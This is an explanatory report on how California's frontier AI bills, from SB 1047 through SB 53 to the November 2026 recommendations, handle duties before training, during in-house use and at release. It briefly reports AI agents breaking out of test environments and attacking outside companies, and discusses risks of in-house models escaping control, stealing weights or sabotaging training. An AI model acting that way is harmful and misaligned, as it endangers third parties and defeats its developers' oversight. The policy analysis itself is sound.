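# Internal-use provisions in California's frontier AI bills, from SB 1047 to SB 53 and after

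## Training, in-house use and release, and how California bills are amended

California is home to some of the world's largest AI companies, and since 2024 its legislature has tried to write safety rules for their most capable systems, known as frontier models. Such a law has to specify when its duties begin. They can begin when a company offers a model to customers, or earlier, while the company is still training the model or when its own staff start using it to write software and do research. Companies and researchers call this staff-only use "internal use" or "internal deployment"; "in-house use" means the same thing.

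So far, duties that would have begun earlier have fared worse in California. State senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 would have made developers adopt safety protocols before they started training a model. The legislature passed it in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The veto also blocked the bill's release duties, so it does not by itself show that timing was the problem. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, included a duty to publish assessments of the risks of in-house use when the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) analysed it in July 2025. The version Newsom signed that September keeps those assessments from the public. The largest developers instead send summaries to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (OES) every three months or on another reasonable schedule, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence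 Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026).

Stronger proposals returned in autumn 2026, after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of test environments and attacked outside companies. In September Newsom ordered state agencies to draft recommendations. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) pointed out that some of them had been in the bill he vetoed. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced the results on 18 November. They include independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, a state power to order an emergency shutdown, and a power to cap the use of AI to design its own successors. None of this is law, and the podcast host Rob Wiblin, who argues for the plan in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue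 AI*, makes clear that it consists of recommendations to a legislature that returns on 7 December.

### From training to release

A developer first trains a model by running a huge amount of text and other data through a network of adjustable numbers, called weights, while a program gradually changes those numbers to improve the network's outputs. The finished weights are a set of files, so anyone who copies them has, for most purposes, taken the model. During and after training, staff and sometimes outside evaluators test what the model can do and whether its safeguards work. In-house use begins when employees start using the model in their work. Release happens when people outside the company get access, through an app, a paid connection for programmers or a download of the weights.

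Companies can use a model in-house for months before releasing it. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before the public launch, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026), a guide for companies on how to report the risks of internal use. The interval may have shortened since then, but the evidence is thin. The guide gives three weeks of outside safety testing for the later GPT-5, but according to a footnote, this figure covers only the access that METR, a nonprofit evaluator, received, so OpenAI's own staff may have had the model for longer.

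Anthropic made an early version of Claude Mythos Preview available inside the company on 24 February 2026, six weeks before announcing the model on 7 April. It then gave the model only to a small set of cybersecurity partners. Anthropic did not plan a general commercial release, on the grounds that the model could find and exploit unknown software flaws on its own and would speed up attacks on major operating systems and browsers. If a law's duties start at release, someone has to decide whether giving a model to a few partners counts as release.

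In-house use also continues after release. Delaney and colleagues include staff use of any version of a public model that has greater capabilities, wider access or weaker safety filters than the released one. Developers keep such versions, including "helpful-only" variants, which lack the public version's safety filters.

Internal use is a concern because a model used inside the company that built it may have access to the training systems, the safety tests and the model weights. If the model got out of control, or an employee misused it, either could steal the weights or sabotage the training of the next model. *AI Behind Closed Doors*, by Stix and colleagues (2025), raises the further concern that companies could use such systems to automate AI research. Delaney and colleagues fear that automated research could move too fast for humans to oversee.

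Others would leave in-house use alone, at least for now. According to the Assembly committee's summary, critics of AI safety rules think the evidence is too limited to justify regulation and expect premature safeguards to stifle innovation. A more traditional view is that the law should apply to a product only when it reaches other people. One part of the theft argument is also weaker than it looks, because Delaney and colleagues themselves judge that an outside hacker would find an in-house model no easier to steal than a released one, and possibly harder. They are concerned instead about insiders and the models.

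### Three points at which a law can attach

A law can impose duties on a developer before training begins, as SB 1047 did. There is no model to test at that point, so the law can only require things the developer can prepare in advance, such as a safety plan, security measures and a means of shutting the model down. This puts precautions in place before there is a model to steal or lose control of, but the developer has to plan for abilities it cannot yet measure.

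A duty can also attach before in-house use. By then the developer can test the model, which solves the main problem with the earlier date, but a regulator cannot easily tell when in-house use is about to begin. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, observe that a public launch produces signals outsiders can see, while internal deployment produces none. Regulators cannot reliably determine on their own which internal systems exist, what those systems can do or how staff use them. There may also be no single moment at which to assess a system, because in-house systems can change continuously when no customer needs a stable version. An assessment made in March may describe a system no longer in use by May.

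SB 53 addresses this point indirectly. Each large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which has to cover how the developer reviews its safeguards when deciding to release a model "or use it extensively internally". The developer must then follow its framework. But as Delaney and colleagues note, the law sets no minimum standard for the framework, so a developer can comply by following a weak one.

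The last point at which a law can apply is before release, where most product regulation has always applied. A launch has a public date. SB 53 requires a developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model.

Whether duties tied to deployment cover in-house use depends largely on how a law defines "deploy". Stix and colleagues examined more than 20 legal texts and found that in most of them the word could mean more than public or commercial release, and some definitions expressly included internal use. European lawyers still disagree about whether the EU AI Act covers in-house use, and *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) treats the question as open. SB 53 rules out the wider meaning. Its July 2025 text defined "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, and it excluded cases where the third party's main purpose was to develop or evaluate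 the model. Under that definition, a company that runs a model only among its own employees has not deployed it, however heavily they rely on it. The bill therefore needs separate clauses to cover in-house use, and its author can cut them without changing the duties that apply at release.

A legislature doesn't have to choose a single date. The November 2026 recommendations call for testing through every stage. Wiblin describes the proposed cap on AI-designed AI as a limit on how much computing power a company may use to have AI systems do AI research. The cap would restrict this in-house work for as long as it continues.

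### What 10^26 operations means

A law has to say which developers it covers, and California's bills have done this largely with compute thresholds, which are based on the number of operations used to train a model. Under SB 53, a frontier developer is one that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. An operation is one step of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers. These definitions usually count floating-point operations, which work on numbers with a fractional part.

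The figure is a 1 followed by 26 zeros. A chip that performs 10^15 operations per second would need 10^11 seconds, or about 3,200 years, to reach the threshold. Ten thousand such chips running continuously would reach it in a little under four months. Wiener told the Assembly committee that the companies in question were spending hundreds of millions of dollars to train their most advanced models.

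A compute threshold is useful in a law concerned with what happens before release because a developer can estimate a model's training compute before the model exists. The July 2025 text of SB 53 directed the state's attorney general, when updating the definition, to consider how far a developer could determine before training whether the rules would apply. Training compute also doesn't depend on release, so a company can cross the threshold with a model it never offers to customers.

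Compute does not measure danger, so a compute threshold excludes a smaller model with a harmful skill and includes a large model without one. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, produced by the expert group that Newsom set up around the time of the veto, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) call thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools". They advise policymakers to keep the power to replace the measure altogether as well as to adjust the number. SB 53 adds a second test, based on revenue. Only a "large frontier developer", whose revenue together with that of its affiliates exceeded $500 million in the preceding year, has to publish a framework or send OES summaries on in-house use. A company with less revenue could train an equally powerful model and use it internally without having to produce either document.

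### How a California bill changes on its way to the governor

Every California bill has an author, the member of the 40-seat Senate or 80-seat Assembly who introduces it. The idea often comes from someone else. The League of California Cities' *navigating the legislative process* (2020) describes a sponsor as a person or group with a proposal who looks for a legislator to author it. In Congress, "sponsor" instead means the legislator who introduces the bill. Wiener was the author of SB 53, and its sponsors were Encode Justice, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action.

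After a 30-day wait, the bill goes to a policy committee that specialises in its subject. A bill that would cost the state money must also get through a fiscal committee. Before the hearing, committee staff publish an analysis that explains what the bill would do and usually lists who supports and opposes it. These analyses are useful for finding out why a clause changed, because staff write them while the bill is still being amended. They are not neutral records, since they can include the committee's own proposals. In the July 2025 analysis of SB 53, the committee proposed a package of amendments, including a revenue test to protect small companies and third-party audits from 2030.

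A bill's text can change in several ways. The author can submit amendments before a hearing, known as author's amendments. Once the committee chair signs them, the house can adopt them "without the benefit of a committee hearing and recommendation", according to the California State Assembly's *Glossary*. A committee can also vote for its own amendments, with or without the author's consent. Legislators call these amendments hostile when the author objects. The whole house can make further changes on the floor. A clause can therefore be removed without a recorded vote on it, and the removal alone does not show who wanted it.

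Companies and campaigners press for changes to a bill through letters that declare a position on it. "Oppose unless amended" means that an organisation opposes the bill as it stands but would drop its opposition if the bill's author made certain changes. The California Chamber of Commerce and a coalition of technology trade groups took this position on SB 53 in July 2025, while the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill outright. The Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's *Committee Policy on Letters of Support and Opposition* (2026) counts "oppose unless amended" as opposition in its published lists but does not list "support if amended" at all. An organisation that broadly likes a bill but wants one thing fixed therefore has some reason to file as an opponent, so being listed as opposed may not mean that it objects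 to the rest of the bill.

Bill authors negotiate over such requests. ITPro's *Big tech is flexing its muscle* reported that when Anthropic asked for changes to SB 1047, Wiener said he had accepted "a number of very reasonable amendments", though not all the changes Anthropic requested.

An ordinary bill needs 21 votes in the Senate and 41 in the Assembly. It goes through committees and a floor vote in the house where it began, then through the same procedure in the other house. If the second house amends it, the first must agree to the new text, which is called concurrence. An early vote count therefore may not reflect support for the later text. The Senate passed Wiener's SB 53 by 37 votes to 0, but the version that the Assembly committee considered in July 2025 had been amended on 8 July, after that vote.

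The governor can then sign the bill, veto it or let it become law without a signature. In 2026 the session closed on 31 August and Newsom had until 30 September to act, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*. Two-thirds of each house, 27 senators and 54 Assembly members, can override a veto. The governor may strike out or reduce individual spending items, but not a safety duty. If he dislikes one clause, he must accept or reject the whole bill, so a bill's author has good reason to find out what he will sign while the bill can still be amended.

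## SB 1047 from February to July 2024: duties before training

Wiener introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024. *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), a staff analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a hearing on 18 June, still described the models the bill would regulate as "not yet known to exist". The most advanced systems at the time had used roughly a tenth of the computing power that would bring them under the bill.

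As introduced, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) applied to any "covered model", meaning one trained with more than 10^26 operations or likely to do about as well on benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models. The legislature later replaced the benchmark criterion with a $100 million threshold for the cost of computing power. The bill contained both the compute and cost thresholds in July, according to the law firm Orrick (2024).

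The bill focused mainly on models with a "hazardous capability", meaning the ability to bring about or enable any of four kinds of harm that would be significantly harder to cause without a covered model. These were mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; $500 million of damage by a model acting on its own, through conduct that would be a crime for a human; and other threats of similar severity.

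Before training, a developer could either certify that the planned model would have no hazardous capability or meet nine duties.

### The safety determination and the limited duty exemption

The February text required every developer of a covered model to determine before training whether it could make a "positive safety determination". To make one, the developer had to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model would have a hazardous capability or come close to having one. It had to leave a safety margin and allow for later changes to the model, such as extra training, new tools or the removal of safeguards. A capability counted even if it would appear only after outside experts fine-tuned the model (trained it further on new data) to bring it out.

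Since nobody can test an untrained model, the bill let the developer make the determination if the planned model would score lower on every relevant benchmark than an existing model already considered safe. The existing model could be one that "manifestly lacks hazardous capabilities" and is too small to fall under the bill, or a covered model with a positive determination of its own.

Suppose one company had trained a covered model, tested it and found nothing hazardous. A second company planning a weaker model could rely on that result before training. A company trying to build the most capable model yet could not, because it expected its model to outperform every model available for comparison. The comparison would therefore mostly have helped companies behind the frontier, while the developers whose plans were hardest to assess would have had to meet the nine duties.

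After training, those developers had to test the model, and a positive determination this time would release them from most of the remaining duties.

A developer that made the determination before training had to certify its basis to the state under penalty of perjury. The version of 20 March was more forgiving of mistakes. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), a developer that made an error in good faith still complied if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it met the other requirements. This protection did not cover unreasonable determinations, such as one that ignored a danger another developer had already found in a comparable model.

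On 16 April the Senate amended the bill again. That version, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), changed the positive safety determination to a "limited duty exemption" and provided that the developer "may", rather than "shall", assess whether it qualified. A developer that did not want the exemption could skip the assessment and meet the full list of duties. By 5 June the bill had also lowered the standard of proof to "reasonable assurance" that the model would have no hazardous capability, and it specified that this did not mean full or practical certainty.

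The Senate passed the bill by 32 votes to 1 on 21 May, with the exemption still in it. In the Assembly, the privacy committee's amendments for the 18 June hearing removed the exemption. Staff quoted the California Chamber of Commerce, which argued that a developer had to train a model to learn whether the model qualified, but could not train it until the developer knew. The Chamber called this "a perpetual catch-22" that would stop companies from training frontier models altogether.

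The second part of that complaint was wrong, because a developer without the exemption could still train its model if it met the other duties. But the Chamber was right that the exemption required evidence that a developer of a leading model could get only by training it. The staff agreed that the timing was confusing. They also thought that, because the bill was based on the assumption that models above a certain size were inherently risky, it made little sense to excuse some of them from everything.

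Industry's complaint about the exemption helped produce a stricter rule. Under the committee's text, every developer of a covered model had to meet the pre-training duties, and good test results afterwards no longer exempted it from the rest of the bill.

### Security, shutdown and the written protocol

The first of the nine duties was cybersecurity. Before training, the developer had to protect the model against theft, misuse, unsafe modification and the escape of its weights. The protections had to suit the risks, including those from "advanced persistent threats", the bill's term for highly skilled and well-resourced attackers.

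The developer also had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown". In February this meant stopping the model and every copy or modified version on all computers in a person's custody or control. Supporters of open-source AI objected that developers who give a model away can't shut down other people's copies. Wiener's amendments of early June made an exception for models offered under open licences, according to *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* by the government-relations firm MultiState. The committee then rewrote the definition to cover the training of a covered model, the model itself and any derivatives under the developer's control. Staff explained that a developer could build the shutdown into the hardware rather than into the model. A company therefore had to be able to halt a training run, long before release, and to shut down the copies its employees were using.

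The written safety and security protocol was the most demanding of the duties. In the February version it had to give reasonable assurance of one of two things: that the developer would not produce a model with a hazardous capability, or that its safeguards would prevent critical harm if it did. The protocol also had to:

- identify the tests and test results that would be enough to rule out a hazardous capability;
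- describe the tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them;
- explain how the tests allowed for fine-tuning and other later changes;
- set out the conditions that would require a full shutdown.

This mostly required the developer to decide before training which tests it would run later and which results would count as passing. Deciding in advance makes it harder to lower the standard after seeing the results, but the bill let developers revise their protocols if they sent an updated copy to the Frontier Model Division, a proposed state office, within 10 business days.

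The 16 April amendments also required the developer to describe in its protocol how its tests addressed the possibility that a covered model could modify models or "create another covered model" in a way that might produce hazardous capabilities. This is an early legislative treatment of automated AI research, which happens largely inside companies. The provision required only this description and did not limit the research itself.

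The developer also had to name senior staff responsible for following the protocol, conduct audits, review the protocol every year and send a copy to the Division. It had to follow all "covered guidance", which in the February version of the bill included official guidance and the industry's own best practices.

The ninth duty was the only pre-training duty that could directly prevent a developer from starting training. It required the developer to "refrain from initiating training" if there remained an unreasonable risk that a person, or the model itself, could use the model's hazardous capabilities to cause critical harm. The committee's June text replaced it with a duty to take other reasonable measures against such risks. The staff analysis explains the committee's main changes one by one but doesn't discuss this one.

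Part of the restriction remained in the protocol, which still had to give reasonable assurance that the developer would not produce a model posing an unreasonable risk. But after the change, the attorney general would have had to show that a protocol or precaution was inadequate, whereas under the February text it would have been enough to show that the developer should not have begun training.

A developer that broke these rules faced a civil penalty of up to 10% of the model's development cost, excluding labour, for a first violation and up to 30% for later ones. A court could also order the developer to delete the model, but only in response to harm or an imminent threat to public safety, so the realistic sanction for a missing protocol discovered before training was a fine.

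### The Frontier Model Division and outside auditors

The bill would have created the Frontier Model Division within the state's Department of Technology. Developers would send it their protocols, certifications and incident reports. The Division would publish summaries of its findings, issue safety guidance, advise the attorney general on possible violations and charge fees to cover its costs.

The Division had no power to approve a protocol or hold up a training run. In June, committee staff likewise denied that the bill created a state-sponsored licensing regime. In the early versions, however, the Division could have tightened the pre-training rules without a new law, because developers had to implement its guidance and their protocols had to meet any further criteria in it. The committee's text required developers only to "consider" the guidance.

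The committee also allowed the Division, from 2027, to change the amount of computing power that made a model a covered model, though not the $100 million cost test. Staff thought a fixed computing threshold could prove too high or too low.

Staff were more worried about fine-tuning. A company that fine-tuned someone else's covered model became responsible for the result only if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations. Below that threshold, the original developer remained responsible. Staff compared a leaked and possibly unreliable estimate that GPT-4's training used 13 trillion tokens (the small chunks of text a model processes) with the roughly 200,000 tokens at which OpenAI reported changes in a fine-tuned model's behaviour. The first figure is 65 million times the second. Staff doubted that a developer could guarantee a model's safety when others could modify it so much.

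The Division's second new power was to accredit auditors. Earlier versions had offered developers outside accreditation but had not required it for using a model. Under the committee's text, from 1 January 2028 a developer would need a certificate of compliance from an accredited auditor before using a covered model or making it available.

The committee placed the Division under a new five-member Board of Frontier Models and moved it to the Government Operations Agency, because the Division would now decide who fell under the law and who could audit them. The governor would appoint three members, from the open-source community, industry and academia. The Assembly speaker and the Senate Rules Committee would appoint one each.

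### How each version treated in-house use

In the February version of the bill, the duties after training depended on "commercial, public, or widespread use" of the model. A developer whose model lacked a positive safety determination had to put safeguards in place before such use began, and could not begin it while an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. The bill did not define "widespread". A model used by several thousand employees might have qualified, but one used by a small research team probably would not have.

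Much of the February bill applied regardless of who used the model. The developer had to keep the pre-training precautions in place during and after training until it could make a positive determination. Its protocol had to make compliance a condition of operating or possessing the model. The developer also had to test the model when training ended, report safety incidents within 72 hours and send the Division an annual certification describing any hazardous capabilities. A company that kept its model in-house would therefore have escaped the ban on risky use, unless that use was widespread, but most of the other duties would still have applied.

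SB 1047 exempted "derivative models" from most of its provisions, and its definition of the term included unmodified copies, even those run by the original developer. Committee staff pointed out that a company could train a model, copy it to different hardware and claim that the copy was exempt. The June amendments closed this loophole by making developers responsible for the copies and modified versions they controlled.

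The June text also added the first duties that expressly applied before a developer's own use of a model. "Before using" a covered model, or making it available for commercial or public use, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause critical harm, put reasonable safeguards in place and make the model's actions traceable. Starting in 2028, the developer would also have needed the auditor's certificate, so the text, read literally, would have required an outside audit before employees could start work with a new model. These rules had no exception for testing, although a developer can hardly assess a model without running it.

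Other parts of the June text restricted in-house use less than the February bill had. Annual certification now applied only while a model was in commercial or public use or available for it. The ban on risky models also covered only commercial or public use, and dropped the word "widespread." Staff described the ban as a prohibition on "using or releasing" dangerous models, which was broader than the text they attached. If a company assessed an in-house model and found it dangerous, the June text required the company to add reasonable safeguards but did not expressly forbid using the model.

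Foley & Lardner (2024), a law firm, published a guide to the bill after the Assembly Judiciary Committee passed it on 2 July. In the copy republished by Mondaq, the firm noted that the restriction made "no mention of private or not-for-profit use" and found its effect on companies with in-house models unclear. An AI company arguably uses a model commercially when its engineers write products with it, but the June text did not define commercial use, so a court would probably have had to decide.

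By 22 August, if a model posed an unreasonable risk, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) barred its developer from using it for any purpose "not exclusively related to the training or reasonable evaluation" of the model or to legal compliance. The assessment duty had the same exception, so testing a model did not itself trigger that duty. Both rules now clearly covered ordinary in-house work, such as writing code or researching the next model.

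The committee's 18 June text does not contain this wording. The Assembly amended the bill on 20 June, 3 July, 19 August and 22 August, and the 20 June amendment was probably the formal adoption of the committee's changes. Foley's description suggests that the wording was added in one of the August amendments, but if the firm was working from the June text, it could have been added on 3 July. Wiener had promised to rework the enforcement and whistleblower provisions with the Judiciary Committee, but the list of his commitments in the June analysis doesn't mention in-house use. The printed bills give the date and house of each amendment but not who proposed it, so they don't establish whose idea the wording was.

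The table sets out the main changes up to July.

| Version | Duty before training | Rule on in-house use | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 February, as introduced | Make a positive safety determination or meet nine duties, including a ban on starting training if an unreasonable risk remains | Testing, annual certification and incident reports apply; the ban covers "commercial, public, or widespread use" | Frontier Model Division, in the Department of Technology |
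| 16 April | The determination becomes an optional limited duty exemption; the protocol must address models that create other models | As in February | As in February |
| 18 June, committee text | No exemption; security, shutdown and a protocol for every covered model; the ban on starting risky training is gone | Assessment and safeguards "before using" a model, with an auditor's certificate from 2028; the ban covers only commercial or public use | Frontier Model Division, in the Government Operations Agency, under the Board of Frontier Models |
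| July, as Foley & Lardner described it | Security, shutdown, a protocol and annual reviews | The ban covers commercial or public use; its effect on in-house models is unclear | Frontier Model Division |

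## Objections to SB 1047 and the amendments of August 2024

Most opponents of SB 1047 campaigned mainly against what they expected after a model's release, such as lawsuits over other people's misuse and an end to freely available model weights. They paid little attention to the duties the bill would have imposed before training. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz set up a website with a form letter for voters to send to their representatives, according to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*. From the New World, a site hostile to the bill, reported that more than 140 start-ups signed a letter led by the start-up investor Y Combinator.

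The Y Combinator letter claimed that developers could go to jail just for failing to foresee misuse. In a reply of 1 July, Wiener (2024) called this "categorically false". The bill required developers to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury, and perjury requires a deliberate lie, so an honest but wrong prediction would not count. In a letter of 2 August, Andreessen Horowitz (2024) answered that executives would still have to swear to uncertain judgments about risk. Their lawyers would tell them to list every danger they could think of, which would make the certificates less informative. This objection is stronger than the one about jail, but it was largely about release, because since June the certification had applied only to models in, or available for, commercial or public use.

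Fewer objections concerned what a developer does before release, and most of those appeared in long letters to Wiener and the legislature.

### Planning tests for a model that does not exist

In a letter to the Assembly Appropriations Committee on 23 July, Anthropic (2024) refused to support the bill without substantial changes. One change concerned the safety protocol, in which a developer had to specify its tests before training. Frontier training runs can last several months, and Anthropic thought it impractical to describe every later test in reproducible detail before a run began.

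Anthropic feared that a legislature or state agency would be wrong about which precautions worked, and that detailed rules would lock the industry into poor ones. It was drawing on experience with its own protocol, the Responsible Scaling Policy, which it had adopted less than a year earlier. Its leaders had spent months drafting the policy and still found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product launch.

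Lofgren (2024), the senior Democrat on the US House science committee, made a broader version of the same argument in a letter of 7 August. She wrote that AI safety science was "still in its infancy" and that no standardised evaluation could yet confirm with confidence that a system could cause a critical harm. She also said the bill forced companies to follow official guidance that did not exist.

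Her claim about guidance was mistaken. *Setting the Record Straight*, a rebuttal from the bill's campaign, pointed out that the bill did not make the guidance binding and that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards body, had published some in July. Replying to Lofgren on 11 August, Wiener (2024) acknowledged that the NIST guidance was still a draft but argued that a legislature that waited for completely clear standards would never pass anything.

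Lofgren's point about immature tests was stronger, and Wiener's reply did not really answer it. But it applies more to testing than to guarding the weights or being able to stop the training run. A developer that cannot predict what a model will be able to do will struggle to choose the right tests for it, but can still take the other two precautions, because neither depends on knowing the model's abilities. Anthropic did not ask the legislature to remove either precaution from the bill.

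Andreessen Horowitz claimed that a developer could not practically know before training whether the bill would cover its model. This argument was weak because coverage depended on the number of operations and the market price of computing power at the start of training, and a company about to spend $100 million on a training run will have estimated both.

### Fines before anyone is hurt

Anthropic's larger complaint was about what it called "pre-harm enforcement". Under the July text, the attorney general could sue over an inadequate protocol even if no accident had happened. The fine for a first violation could reach about $10 million, even for a model that only just qualified.

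Anthropic proposed that the state require developers to write and publish protocols but let them decide the contents. A developer would share liability for a catastrophe if a protocol that fell short of best practice had materially contributed to it, even if someone else had misused the model. The state could act before a catastrophe only if a developer failed to write, publish or follow its protocol, made false statements about it, or created an imminent risk of catastrophe.

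Wiener had described the bill as though it already worked much like this. In his July letter, he wrote that the attorney general could sue only if a developer neglected its safety evaluation or precautions and a catastrophe then occurred. The June text was broader because it did not make fines depend on harm.

This objection matters a great deal for in-house activity. If fines depend on harm, a company that trains a model with poor security pays nothing as long as nobody steals the model, and outsiders probably never learn that it took the risk. Anthropic argued that the threat of liability would make companies careful in advance, and that they knew better than a state agency which precautions worked. That is plausible for damage a company can afford to pay for, but less so for mass casualties, because the damages could exceed everything the company owns, and beyond that point a larger catastrophe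 costs it nothing extra.

In its June analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) had quoted the opposite view from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. The center warned that regulation will almost certainly come too late if it waits for concrete harm.

### Models that never leave the company

Andreessen Horowitz made the clearest case against regulating in-house activity at all, complaining that the bill would apply to developers "even if they never commercialize or sell their AI model publicly". The firm argued that technology regulation normally starts when a product reaches consumers, and that American companies had succeeded partly because they could research and publish freely before then. It cited strict product liability as an example, under which a company is liable for a defective product only if it has sold or distributed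 it.

The firm may well have been right about how American law had treated software, but that does not settle how the law should treat a model that is dangerous before anyone buys it. Its legal comparison was also selective, because negligence law does not depend on a sale. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, a guide to the amended bill, pointed out that everyone already has to take reasonable care in what they do. A company can be careless with a model it has never sold. In its letter, the firm did not discuss the main dangers of an unreleased model, which are theft of the weights and loss of control by the developer.

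The firm also considered the bill unnecessary because the law already forbids building weapons of mass destruction or carrying out large cyberattacks. It believed the state should punish bad conduct rather than target a technology.

Anthropic answered this objection well in the letter in which it declined to support the bill. If a terrorist plans an attack on a laptop, nobody blames the manufacturer, which could not realistically have prevented it. But a developer can in principle train an AI system to avoid destructive behaviour, so Anthropic thought that developers had a duty to investigate catastrophic misuse and take reasonable measures against it. Punishing bad conduct also does little when there is no human culprit, and one of the bill's four critical harms was damage caused by a model acting on its own, which could happen inside the company that built it.

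Wiener did not make this case himself. In his July letter he summarised the bill as a safety evaluation before release, plus basic precautions such as being able to shut down a model still in the developer's possession. He stressed that the large companies had already publicly committed to the testing. This was a good reply to the charge that the bill was burdensome, but he did not explain why the state should regulate a model that no outsider would ever use. He did not explain it in his letter to Lofgren either, written nine days after Andreessen Horowitz had raised the point.

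### Shutdown and open weights

Lofgren predicted that companies would stop publishing model weights if the law held them liable for what others did with them, and that smaller companies would then lose access to advanced models they could not afford to build. She cited a July 2024 federal report that advised the government to monitor open-weight models but not restrict them yet.

Lofgren also objected to the shutdown duty, arguing that no entrepreneur would build a product on an AI system if its developer could "pull the plug at any time". Wiener replied that the duty covered only models in the developer's possession and ended once someone else had downloaded the weights. Lofgren's worry does apply to models that customers use over the internet, but the company running such a service can switch it off with or without SB 1047.

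Andreessen Horowitz disputed Wiener's reading. The firm noticed that in the June definition of "full shutdown" the words about control applied only to derivatives of a covered model, and concluded that a developer would have to be able to shut down the model itself wherever it was running. This was literally correct but made little practical difference, because the bill counted even an unmodified copy as a derivative. A copy on a stranger's computer was therefore a derivative outside the developer's control, which the shutdown requirement did not cover.

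The firm also feared that hackers could exploit a shutdown mechanism, as they could a backdoor in encryption. The Assembly committee had largely dealt with this in June by allowing a hardware shutdown, because a company can cut off its own computers without adding a secret weakness to the software it gives away. None of these objections applied to stopping a training run or shutting down the copies that employees use.

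The dispute over open weights was therefore almost entirely about release. A company that keeps a model in-house has no downstream users. But heavier liability for published weights gives companies a reason not to release their models, which makes the rules for in-house use more important.

Few university researchers could hope to spend $100 million on training a model, so the bill would have affected them mainly if companies stopped publishing weights for them to study. Lofgren credited open source and open science with most of the discoveries behind modern AI. The AI Alliance, which includes university laboratories and companies, published a statement against the bill, according to From the New World. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, also opposed it, and Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the US House, cited her when announcing her own opposition. In *Lies and deception*,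 a fierce attack on the bill's opponents, Lovely accused Li of making false claims about the bill.

Start-ups argued that the bill would soon reach them even though it covered only models costing more than $100 million. Andreessen Horowitz claimed that training costs at early-stage companies "routinely" exceeded that figure. It cited as evidence the amounts that start-ups had raised from investors, rather than what they had spent on training a single model.

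### Whether California should act at all

OpenAI opposed the bill on different grounds. In its letter to Wiener of 21 August, OpenAI (2024) argued that the federal government should regulate frontier models because they affect national security and competition with China. It said that federal agencies had the expertise on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California. OpenAI did not criticise the duties that applied before training, and it said that it supported the bill's focus on the safe development and deployment of frontier systems.

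Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). He had already answered the argument for federal regulation in his letter to Lofgren, writing that, apart from a ban on TikTok, Congress had passed no major technology law since the days of floppy disks and still had not passed a data privacy law. In August, Anthropic agreed that the federal government might in theory be the best place to handle these risks, but it also doubted that Congress would act in time.

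Andreessen Horowitz added a constitutional objection. States may not burden interstate commerce out of proportion to the local benefit, and courts presume that a state's laws do not apply outside its borders. Wiener said the bill applied to developers doing business in California. The firm replied that the text contained no such requirement.

OpenAI's argument did not distinguish between in-house use and release, but the constitutional objection may be stronger for in-house use. A company that sells a model to Californians has an obvious connection with the state. If a company in Texas trains a model there and only its Texan employees use it, the connection is much weaker, even if the company sells other products in California. None of the letters discussed this difference.

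OpenAI had earlier been open to scrutiny before training. The Assembly committee's analysis reprinted a 2023 open letter, signed by the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell among others, that called for a pause in training the most powerful systems. The letter quoted an OpenAI statement that it might at some point be important "to get independent review before starting to train future systems". Wiener also reminded Lofgren that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had recommended to the US Senate that the government license advanced models. SB 1047 was milder than either idea because developers did not need permission to begin training.

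Two former OpenAI researchers publicly criticised the company's opposition to SB 1047, according to DailyAI's *Whistleblowers criticize OpenAI’s opposition to AI safety bill* (2024). The Assembly committee had opened its analysis with a June letter in which current and former employees of frontier AI companies warned that their employers had strong financial incentives to avoid oversight. Their warning, though not about SB 1047, is particularly relevant to in-house use, which is usually visible only to employees.

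The bill's best-known scientific supporters were the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who Wiener said had endorsed it. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice sponsored the bill.

### The amendments of 15 August

The Assembly Appropriations Committee passed the bill in mid-August with amendments that the Los Angeles Times (2024) described as making it "more palatable to Silicon Valley". Nathan Calvin, in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, explained them on behalf of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. Many resemble the requests in Anthropic's July letter:

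| Anthropic's request in July | The amended bill |
|---|---|
| Before any harm, enforce only against missing or ignored protocols, false statements and imminent catastrophic risks | Most fines require harm or an imminent threat; court orders remain possible earlier |
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Abolished, but the Government Operations Agency takes over its main powers |
| Consider the quality of the protocol when judging whether a developer took reasonable care | Adopted |
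| Stop requiring complete, reproducible test details before training | Developers record specific tests before use or release |
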